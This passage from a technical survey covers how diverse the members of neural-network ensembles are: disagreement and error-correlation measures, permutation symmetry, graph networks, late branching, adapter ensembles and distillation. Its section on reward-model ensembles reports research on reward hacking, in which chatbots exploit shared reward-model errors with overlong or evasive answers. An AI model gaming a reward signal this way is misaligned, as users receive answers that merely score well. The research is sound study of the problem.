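When members predict numbers, the natural measure is the variance of their predictions, which is the spread from the ambiguity decomposition. For two classes, one can treat the outcome as 1 for A and 0 for B and split its variance in the same way as the entropy:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + average of (pₘ − p̄)²

The last term is the predictive variance. If two members both predict a probability of 0.50, the total variance is 0.25, all of it within the members' own predictions. If they predict 0.99 and 0.01, the total is also 0.25, but 0.24 of it comes from the difference between their predictions.

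Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, derived how mutual information depends on the variance of the members' logits, which for two classes are the logarithms of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. When the logits differ only slightly, mutual information in natural-log units is approximately

½ · p̄(1 − p̄) · (variance of the logits)

The same variation in logits thus produces about 25 times as much mutual information when the average probability is 0.50 as when it is 0.99. On input 9, where the members are close, the formula gives 0.030 bits and the exact value is 0.029. On input 8, where they are far apart, the formula gives 0.87 bits, but the exact value is 0.53.

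Geometric spread behaves much like mutual information when members' predictions are close. In the last section's example, where the two members predicted 0.9 and 0.5, geometric spread was 0.112 and mutual information is 0.102, both in natural-log units. When members predict whole distributions over numbers, variance and mutual information can diverge. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that they match loosely if each member's distribution is close to a bell curve and the curves have roughly equal widths. Variance doesn't capture differences in shape, such as when one member's distribution has a single peak and another's has two.

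### Accurate members have less room to disagree

Counting errors shows how accuracy limits disagreement. An input that both members get wrong adds two errors to the pair's total, and an input that only one gets wrong adds one. Dividing by two gives an identity that Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses to examine these measures:

average error rate = double fault + ½ · disagreement

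Here disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which exactly one of two members is right. If their average error rate is e, disagreement equals 2(e − double fault), where double fault is the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong, so disagreement cannot exceed 2e. The same limit holds if disagreement instead counts every input on which the two predicted labels differ, for any number of classes, because two labels can differ only where at least one of them is wrong.

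| Error rate of each member | Maximum disagreement | Disagreement if errors are independent (two classes) | Independent disagreement ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 1.9 |

Two members with 30% error rates disagree more than four times as often as two with 5% error rates, even when both pairs make independent errors. Ranking ensembles by raw disagreement therefore tends to favour inaccurate members.

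Kim tested ensembles of three language models with a measure he calls strict diversity, the share of inputs that at least one of two models gets wrong. Its rank correlation with the average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99 on three benchmarks, so it measured little more than how inaccurate the models were. Raw disagreement is more informative when comparing ensembles of equal average accuracy, because the identity then implies that each extra percentage point of disagreement comes with half a point less double fault.

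Researchers often divide disagreement by the error rate. Fort and colleagues did this because less accurate networks have more chances to give different wrong answers. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) reported disagreement equal to 94.6% of the average error rate for 30 networks of varied architectures and 76.7% for 30 networks of the same architecture.

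Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, connected this ratio to the gain from voting. They assumed competence, which roughly means that majorities of any size are right at least as often as they are wrong. For a large ensemble and two classes, voting then removes a fraction of the average member's error that is at most the ratio and at least the ratio minus 1. If the average error rate is 10% and the members disagree on 5% of inputs, the ratio is 0.5 and voting removes at most half the error. If they disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and voting removes at least half.

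The ratio still varies with accuracy, as the last column of the table shows: independent errors give 1.4 at one error rate and 1.9 at another. Error correlation is zero in all three rows. Error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take as their starting point, also corrects for chance. Let c be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c₀ the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Error consistency is

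(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

In the ten-input example, c is 0.80 and c₀ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so error consistency is 0.375. It equals the error correlation here because both members have the same error rate.

Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ, and it ignores confidence. Goel and colleagues replaced c with the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its output probabilities, and changed c₀ accordingly. Their measure, CAPA, therefore distinguishes between different mistakes and still corrects for accuracy.

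### Choosing the inputs

All of these values depend on the inputs used to compute them. Networks that classify every training example correctly, which Theisen and colleagues call interpolating, have a disagreement rate of zero on the training set, however much they differ elsewhere. Their error correlation is undefined there because they make no errors. Researchers therefore need to measure diversity on examples that no member has trained on.

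Measured diversity also depends on the test inputs. Fort and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is mutual information up to a constant factor, among separately trained networks and among variants of a single network. The separately trained networks differed more, and the gap was larger on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. On photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the training classes, the divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks and 0.153 for snapshots from one training run.

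Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar dependence in language models. Members' predictions differed more on chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on general web text. The researchers also grouped tokens (words or parts of words) by how hard they were to predict. As model size increased, differences between members shrank more slowly on the hard tokens than on the easy ones. A test of mostly easy text would therefore make large models look more alike than a test of hard text would.

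A fair comparison of two ensembles uses the same inputs for both, and these should resemble the inputs the ensembles will receive in use. The disagreement rate, predictive variance and mutual information suit this purpose because they don't require labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compares the disagreement rate with the test error as a way of estimating accuracy, which a later section discusses.

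### Correcting for small ensembles

Predictive variance and mutual information also depend on the number of members, M. The expected spread in the last section contained the factor 1 − 1/M, because each member pulls the average towards its own prediction. Two members therefore have, on average, half the variance of all the networks that the same training recipe could produce. Five members have 80% of it and ten have 90%.

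Multiplying the measured variance by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members, removes this bias if the members are independent draws from that population. In the ten-input example, S is 2, so the predictive variance rises from 0.019 to 0.039. Disagreement averaged over distinct pairs needs no correction. Kuncheva and Whitaker proved that the variance of members' right-or-wrong votes equals this average multiplied by (S − 1)/(2S), which contains the inverse of the correction factor.

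Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also applied the correction to mutual information, because it behaves like a variance when members make similar predictions. They caution that their members were not generally independent draws. The correction can also fail when predictions are far apart. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the correction would double the mutual information from 0.92 to 1.84 bits, but mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes.

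Christensen and colleagues instead used the jackknife, which recomputes the measure leaving out one member at a time and estimates the bias from the change. With two members, the jackknife also doubles the measure, because a single member has no disagreement. When members disagree strongly, using a larger ensemble is safer than correcting for the bias.

### Joint errors

Input 10 in the example has zero disagreement by every label-free measure, yet both members predict the wrong class with high confidence. How often members make the same mistake depends on their error rates and the correlation between their errors.

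Let E₁ be 1 when the first member is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ likewise for the second. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both members are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate, which is the double fault from earlier. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

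joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases where two language models both accept a false claim.

The error rates alone also set limits. Two members cannot be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong at all, so the joint rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. At least one member is wrong on a share p₁ + p₂ − joint of the inputs, and this share cannot exceed 1, so the joint rate is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For two-class members with error rates of 10% and 5%, the possibilities are:

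| How the errors overlap | Joint error rate | Correlation ρ | Disagreement rate | Better member's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −0.08 | 15% | 100% |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.5% | 0 | 14% | 90% |
| As often as possible | 5% | 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

Two members can err together ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent, without any change in either member's accuracy. Because their error rates differ, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.69, even when the better member errs only when the other does.

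Two members whose errors are less correlated can still be wrong together more often if their error rates are higher. Two members with error rates of 10% and an error correlation of 0.5 are both wrong on 5.5% of inputs, while two with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.2 are both wrong on 7.2%.

Without labels, one cannot infer the joint error rate from disagreement. The independent pair in the table disagrees on 14% of inputs. If both members also became wrong on another 20% of inputs that they previously both got right, their error rates would rise to 30% and 25% and their joint error rate to 20.5%, but they would still disagree on 14%.

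Inputs that are logically related can reveal some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both models accept a false claim. The bound can be far below the actual rate because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which produce no contradiction within or between the models.

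## Why separately trained networks can be redundant

Ensemble members are redundant when their predictions are so alike that averaging them gains almost nothing. This can happen even when training runs with different random seeds end with different weights. Deep ensembles have some redundancy because their members share data, an architecture and a training method. Substitutes that need less compute usually have more, because their members also share part of their training or most of their weights.

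### Swapping two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how different weights can give the same function. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, which are intermediate values between the inputs and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. In network A,

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), output = 3h₁ − h₂

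For the inputs 3 and 1, the hidden units are 5 and 4 and the output is 11. Network B has the same units in the opposite order:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), output = −h₁ + 3h₂

Its hidden units are 4 and 5, and its output is again 11. The two outputs match for every input, a property called permutation symmetry, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference.

From left to right, A's weights are (2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −1) and B's are (1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3). Their cosine similarity is −4/17, or about −0.24, so the weight vectors point in partly opposite directions even though the two networks compute the same function.

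A layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its weights. One of the digit classifiers in Zamyatin and colleagues' experiments had layers of 64, 32 and 16 hidden units, which allow 64! · 32! · 16! arrangements, or about 7 × 10¹³⁷. Rescaling adds infinitely many more, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

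Averaging the weights of A and B, by contrast, changes the function. The result is (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 1, 1), a network whose two hidden units are identical and don't depend on x₂. For the inputs 3 and 1, it outputs 9 instead of 11. So if a network with averaged weights performs badly, the original networks had different weights, but they may still have computed the same function.

Permutation symmetry only makes it possible for separate runs to reach the same function. Finding out whether they do requires comparing their predictions.

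### Separate runs and samples around one solution

In 2019, Fort and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random starts with variants of a single trained network. They made the variants by taking snapshots during its training, moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing new weights from a normal distribution fitted to weights from the training run.

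As the last section noted, separate runs differed more in their predictions than the variants did, and the gap was larger on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

Fort and colleagues concluded that each random start leads to its own region of good solutions, with its own pattern of predictions, while sampling around one solution stays within its region. Many approximations to Bayesian inference aim to average over all plausible weights, but in practice they cover only the area around one solution and so miss the variety between regions. Zamyatin and colleagues still describe this as a leading explanation of why deep ensembles work.

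The result is a relative one. Separate runs can give more diverse predictions than local variants do and still share most of their errors.

### What the members have in common

Redundancy is clearest when a model family has only one best solution. Suppose each member is a straight line fitted by least squares to three points on the curve y = x², at x = −1, 0 and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of 2/3, and training reaches it from every starting point. At x = 3, all the members predict 2/3, but the true value is 9. The members don't disagree at all, yet their error is large because no straight line can follow the curve.

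Neural networks are flexible, but their architecture still limits what they can represent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the resulting error capacity loss, the gap between the best prediction an architecture can make and the true probabilities. Disagreement among ensemble members that share that architecture cannot reveal this error.

Shared training data can also make networks redundant. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. Grass then predicts the label as well as the cow's shape does. If the architecture detects grass more easily than shape, networks will tend to learn to use grass whatever their random seed, and all the ensemble's members may then miss a cow on a beach.

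Many functions fit the same training data, and a given training method tends to reach some of them more readily than others. In theory, this preference can remove the effect of the random seed entirely. As their layers become infinitely wide, networks with the same architecture converge to the same function under certain conditions on the initial weights and learning rate.

Adding more randomness to the same training recipe may not increase diversity much. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared small language models that differed only in their initial weights with models that also differed in the order of their training data. Varying the order raised the spread by only about 4% on average.

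### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. In a message-passing graph network, each layer updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tests whether ensembling helps these networks as much as it helps image classifiers. It uses five-member ensembles on eight datasets and repeats each experiment ten times.

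The main measure was a likelihood ratio, exp(loss of a single network − loss of the ensemble). A ratio of 1.20 means that, on a geometric average, the ensemble gives the correct answers 20% more probability than a single network does. Image classifiers in earlier papers had gained roughly 20%. Graph classifiers gained less than 1% on three datasets and about 1% on a fourth, the citation network Cora. On another citation network, CiteSeer, the single network and the ensemble both had a loss of 0.929.

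The gains were very small. On regression tasks, the typical gain was about 5% and the largest was about 14%, with a wide confidence interval. Ensembles of ten did no better. The gain in a comparable vision task was roughly 20%, but the vision figures come from other papers with different tasks and architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph.

Even these gains owed little to disagreement among the members. In the numerical tasks, each member predicted both a value and a variance. The researchers combined the ensemble's average value with the variance from one randomly chosen member, and on two of three datasets this hybrid had nearly the same loss as the full ensemble. Averaging made the predicted values slightly more accurate, but disagreement added almost nothing to the uncertainty estimate.

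The worst failure was on a road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds between measured points. A baseline that predicted the same average and variance for every location had a loss of 1.37. The single graph network had a loss of 2.51 because it was overconfident, and the ensemble was hardly better at 2.39. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points, had a loss of 0.98.

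Vieira and colleagues also tested ensembles under distribution shift on two datasets, training on nodes in sparsely connected neighbourhoods and testing on nodes in dense ones. Accuracy fell considerably, and on one dataset the share of variance the ensemble explained dropped from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on the other, so the members' predictions stayed similar even as their errors grew.

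When the researchers averaged the weights of an ensemble into one network, the resulting network generally did worse than a single member, as in the example of A and B. They conclude that the members have different weights but compute nearly the same function.

### The smoothing account

Vieira and colleagues trace this agreement to message passing, which makes the predictions for neighbouring nodes similar. They argue that each member's deviation from the ensemble's average prediction is close to zero at the labelled training nodes, because all the members fit the labels. If predictions change little from one node to the next, so do the deviations, which can therefore become large only at nodes poorly connected to the training nodes.

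To make this exact, they measure roughness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. If every member fits the training labels exactly, then

total variance of the predictions ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, and E_min is the lowest energy with which any prediction can fit the labels. The number λ is large when the unlabelled nodes have strong connections to labelled ones. (Formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix restricted to the unlabelled nodes.)

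For example, a graph might have three nodes in a row, with labels 0 and 2 on the outer nodes and no label on the middle one. A member that predicts z for the middle node has an energy of z² + (2 − z)², which has a minimum of 2 at z = 1. A member that predicts 1 + d has an energy of 2 + 2d². If the members' average energy is 2.5, which is 0.5 above the minimum, then d² averages 0.25, so the variance of the predictions cannot exceed 0.25. The formula gives the same bound, since λ is 2 here.

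With nine unlabelled nodes between the two labelled ones, λ falls to about 0.098. The same spare energy then allows a total variance of 5.1, or 0.57 per unlabelled node.

A row of 100 nodes illustrates the idea. Ordinary networks, which don't use the edges, disagreed freely on the nodes between the training nodes. Graph networks disagreed less, and deeper graph networks, which smooth more, barely disagreed.

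Chameleon, the dataset with the largest gain, is also consistent with this explanation. Its neighbouring nodes often have different labels, so a network must change its predictions from node to node to fit them, and this can allow separately trained networks to disagree more.

The theorem explains only part of the experimental results. It gives an upper limit that depends on ρ, but doesn't guarantee that ρ is small after training. It also covers only predictions about nodes, yet ensembles gained little in classifying whole molecules too. And it doesn't explain why a Bayesian graph network, which samples its weights around one solution, beat both the deep ensemble and the constant baseline on the road network, with a loss of 1.32. That result is contrary to the pattern in Fort and colleagues' experiments, where sampling around one solution produced less diversity than separate training.

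### Wide networks as implicit ensembles

Smoothing is specific to graphs, but in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch proposes a cause of redundancy that could affect any large network. He starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles.

If two of four networks are certain that an image belongs to class A and the other two are certain that it belongs to class B, their mutual information is 1 bit. If we pair each network that chose A with one that chose B and treat each pair as a single member, both members output 50/50. The mutual information between them is then zero, because all the disagreement is within the pairs. In general, the mutual information of all the networks equals the mutual information between groups plus the average mutual information within groups. As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches the average over all possible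 networks, so the mutual information between groups shrinks to zero.

Kirsch demonstrated this with ten groups of small networks trained on four points from a sine curve. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, the disagreement between the groups shrank, even far from the training points, where the networks had the least information. It also shrank between groups of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

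He then divided 24 image classifiers into groups in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on unfamiliar images fell and became a slightly worse signal for detecting them. Part of the fall came from having fewer groups, since two members show on average only half the variance of a large population. The sine-curve experiment avoids this problem because it kept the number of groups at ten.

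The hypothesis is that a wide layer in a single network works somewhat like an ensemble, because each unit in the next layer sums over many units whose differences partly cancel. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree because each has already averaged out differences among its own units.

Some evidence supports the idea that separately trained networks can be redundant. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at several widths. As the networks became wider, mutual information, which measures their disagreement, fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved slightly.

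In another experiment he took a single wide network and trained ten masks, each of which kept some of its weights and removed the rest. The training favored masks that differed from one another and classified the training images well. The ten resulting sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the full width. The wide network may already have contained this variety, but the training may have created some of it by favoring different masks. The sub-networks' combined entropy detected unfamiliar images less well than the original network's entropy.

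Kirsch did not need masks for large pretrained image classifiers. These networks divide an image into tiles and average over them near the end, so he removed the averaging step and treated each tile's prediction as an ensemble member. For one group of architectures, splitting the network into 49 members made it easier to tell which predictions to reject but worsened calibration. Kirsch concludes that the results are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it.

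### Sharing part of the training

Training networks separately takes a lot of compute, so people often train one network for a while, copy it, and continue training the copies separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this late branching reduces the spread among the networks. They used small language models, with 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Each model trained on 200 bytes of text per parameter.

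The researchers copied models at four points. A copy then saw the same remaining text as its parent but in a different order, with all its weights free to change. For comparison, they trained pairs with different initial weights and a different data order from the beginning. If b is the amount of training before the copy and T the total, the share of spread lost relative to such an independent pair was about

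0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

The exponent is close to one half, so the loss grows roughly as the square root of the shared fraction, steeply at first and then more slowly.

| Share of training in common | Spread kept, by the formula | Spread kept, range over six model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 30% | 25–38% |

The measured ranges come from a different collection of text from the one behind the formula, but the fit was similar on both.

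Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread. It saves only a quarter of the training compute for a pair of models, since each model still needs its own second half, and would save 40% for five models. Branching with a tenth of training left would lose about 82% of the spread, although this figure extrapolates beyond the latest branch the researchers tested.

Individual losses do not show whether an ensemble's members are redundant. In one comparison at 2.8 million parameters, the average member loss was 1.542 bits per byte both for an independent pair and for a branched pair, which had shared 62.5% of its training. Combining the members lowered the loss by 0.030 for the independent pair and by 0.007 for the branched pair.

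Sharing initial weights did little by itself to reduce the spread between networks. Copies made after 0.5% of the training shared their parents' initial weights and first updates, yet they kept nearly all the spread of independent pairs. At the end of training, the correlation between their weights and their parents' was still 0.37 to 0.58, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for copies made after 62.5% of the training. Weight similarity therefore helps to rank branches of a single run, where the units keep their order, but it is a poor measure of how much their functions differ.

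The formula holds only over a limited range. If b equals T, the two models are identical, so the loss of spread must be 100%, but the formula gives 86%. There was also only one parent and one independent partner at each size, so the results give little evidence about variation between repeated experiments.

### Members that differ only in adapters

Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network trains further on new data, often changes only a small set of added weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so together they have 12,288 trainable weights, about 2% of the number in W. A LoRA ensemble is one frozen network with several separately trained pairs of B and A.

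Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze each model after 62.5% of its training, then trained two adapters for it on the remaining text, using different random seeds and data orders. The adapter pairs had a quarter to half the spread of full copies branched from the same point, and 9–18% of the spread of independent pairs.

Even with a rank half the network's width, the adapters kept less than half the spread of full copies. At every size tested, combining two adapters gave a higher loss than continuing to train one full model. But the adapters also differed from the full copies in learning rate and in how their training restarted, so low rank may not be the only cause of the smaller spread.

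*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter and colleagues, 2024) tested adapter ensembles on classification tasks and reached a more favourable result. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that it found good diversity and calibration, but they note that it used a different baseline, an ensemble whose members were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Such a baseline lacks any diversity that separate pretraining would have supplied, so adapters can match it and still be far less diverse than independently pretrained models.

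The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In the language-model experiments, adapters also had less spread than full copies of the same pretrained model, which is closer to the comparison Mühlematter and colleagues made. The tasks differed too, and learning to classify new data may leave adapters more room to diverge than continuing to predict the same kind of text.

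### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble shares even more, with all members using one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i also has its own two lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. Its weight in row a and column b is the shared weight multiplied by the a-th number in rᵢ and the b-th number in sᵢ. Training adjusts both W and the lists, whereas the shared matrices in a LoRA ensemble stay fixed. In Zamyatin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, four BatchEnsemble members had 11.22 million parameters in total, compared with 11.17 million for a single network and 44.71 million for four separate networks.

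The members were nearly identical. The researchers measured their mutual information on three sets of images and compared it with that of a deep ensemble and of dropout, which makes four predictions with one network, switching off random units each time.

| Test images | Deep ensemble | Dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Most severely corrupted photographs | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
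| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's other results were close to those of a single network. On the corrupted photographs, its calibration error was 0.308, compared with 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the deep ensemble. Its accuracy was slightly below the single network's. When every member trained on every example, BatchEnsemble saved little training time, taking 61 minutes compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

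A test with a small digit classifier gave a similar result. BatchEnsemble's members almost always assigned the same label, even to corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1.

Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks. This alone would not make the members redundant, since a small set of weight combinations can still produce very different functions. But some of the changes BatchEnsemble can make to a member's weights do not affect its function. For example, if rᵢ doubles the output of a ReLU unit and the next layer's sᵢ halves it, the function stays the same.

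The finding may not hold at larger scale. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider and deeper networks and at least three times as many passes through the training data, but it did not measure diversity. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the larger networks but did not test those settings.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

Redundant ensemble members can have practical consequences when developers train chatbots. Developers fine-tune a network, the reward model, on pairs of answers to predict which one people preferred. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes, because an answer that one member mistakenly scores highly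 would get lower scores from the others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes.

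The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the model making the choice tended to overrate the answers it chose, as did larger models.

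Tuning a language model to score highly on one of the reward models increased the disagreement further, most of all between those with different pretraining seeds. The tuning itself causes a distribution shift because it moves the language model's answers away from those the reward models were trained on.

The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five, taking the average of their scores, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. Ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds worked better than single reward models, and those with different pretraining seeds did better still. This agrees with the late-branching results, since members that share their pretraining separate only near the end of training.

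Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question. Because the members agreed, no way of combining their scores could correct this, including a penalty for disagreement. The five pretrained models still shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human preferences. A later section covers whether models from different developers share fewer errors.

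Coste and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic, arguing that reward ensembles are effective against reward hacking. But, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, that work relied on synthetic preference labels and did not vary the pretraining. Later work reduced the computing resources that reward ensembles need, in one case by using LoRA adapters and in another by averaging the weights of several reward models. Both approaches start from a single pretrained model, so they lack the diversity in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

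## How distillation reduces diversity

Networks that learn from the same outputs can become alike even if they share no weights and no part of a training run. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is an already trained model or ensemble. Developers use distillation mainly to save computing, because a student can be much smaller than its teacher and one student can replace an ensemble. Distillation can reduce diversity when several students learn from one teacher, when one student replaces an ensemble, and when networks learn from each other during training.

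### Soft labels and temperature

An ordinary training label, or hard label, gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A teacher's output is a soft label, such as 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "car". The probabilities for the wrong classes also carry information, in this case that the cat looks more like a dog than like a car.

A confident teacher gives the wrong classes such small probabilities that the differences between them barely affect the loss. Distillation therefore often divides the scores that enter the softmax by a temperature τ. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 4 turns the probabilities above into 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. This keeps their order but makes the smaller ones affect the loss more.

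Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed the standard loss in 2015. In the notation of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, it is

loss = α · (cross-entropy with the hard label) + (1 − α) · L_KD

L_KD = −τ² · [sum over classes c of t(c) · log s(c)]

Here t(c) and s(c) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class c, both at temperature τ, and α sets how much the hard labels count. L_KD is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature shrinks the loss's gradients by a factor of about τ², and multiplying the loss by τ² offsets this. When the teacher is an ensemble, t comes from the members' average prediction.

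The members of a deep ensemble train on identical hard labels and still end up different, so sharing labels is not enough to make networks alike. Explaining how distillation reduces diversity therefore requires explaining why soft labels affect networks differently from hard labels.

### Why soft labels push students towards the same features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives one explanation, which assumes that the data are "multi-view", meaning that each class has several features and any one of them is usually enough to recognise it. For example, a network can identify a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels.

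In their simplest example, class 1 has the features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. In each class, 80% of the images contain both features, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second. Every image also contains one feature from the other class at a tenth of the normal strength.

A network that trains on hard labels quickly learns one feature per class, and its random initial weights determine which. Suppose it learns v₁ and v₃. It then classifies 90% of the training images correctly, and those images stop contributing much to the loss. The other 10% are too few for it to learn a new feature, so it memorises them by their random noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

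A network that learns v₂ and v₄ is also 90% accurate, but it misclassifies different images, so averaging the two networks' outputs corrects both sets of errors. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature of a given class, five networks all learn the same one only one time in 16.

When an image contains v₁, v₂ and a trace of v₃, an ensemble that has learned all four features gives it a score of about 2 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2. A student that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives class 2 a score of 0. The student's label is correct, but its output doesn't match the ensemble's, so training keeps changing its weights until it learns v₃ too. Microsoft Research illustrates this with a car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes. If the ensemble rates the image as 10% cat, a student must learn to detect headlights to reproduce that 10%.

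Networks trained on hard labels can therefore each learn a different subset of the features, while training on an ensemble's soft labels pushes every student towards learning all of them. As the students learn more of the same features, their predictions differ less.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer image networks and data with many classes. A single network has an error of about 0.5μ, where μ depends on the data. An ensemble, or a student distilled from it, has an error of at most 0.01μ. A student distilled from a single network has an error of at most 0.26μ, because it learns some features from its own random initialization and others from its teacher, much like an ensemble of two networks.

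Real networks are deeper, so the researchers also looked for signs of the same process in practice. They tested whether ensembles do better simply because they are larger. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, an ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks reached 76.85% accuracy, against 71.66% for one network. Training the sum of ten such networks as a single large model gave only 68.88%, so the ensemble's gain did not come from its size.

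In another test, new networks received the outputs of an intermediate layer of a trained network as their input. Reducing this input from 128 channels to 16 lowered the accuracy of single networks from 78.53% to 74.93%, but that of their ensemble only from 81.84% to 81.74%. This fits the idea that the data contain several features, each sufficient for classification, and that an ensemble collects them. Ensembles did not improve accuracy on artificial data made of random Gaussian inputs, which lack such features.

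Allen-Zhu and Li go further and question whether ensembles work by reducing variance at all, partly because separately trained networks have nearly equal accuracy. That argument is weaker, because two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different images, and averaging removes this variation on individual images. Their theory is more convincing as an explanation of where the variation comes from.

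### Ensembles of distilled networks

If the theory is right, an ensemble of students should gain less than an ensemble of ordinary networks. Allen-Zhu and Li distilled an ensemble of ten networks into a student of the same architecture, repeated this with ten random seeds, and averaged the ten students. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Architecture | Ordinary network | Ensemble of ten | Distilled network | Ensemble of ten distilled |
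|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 75.60% |
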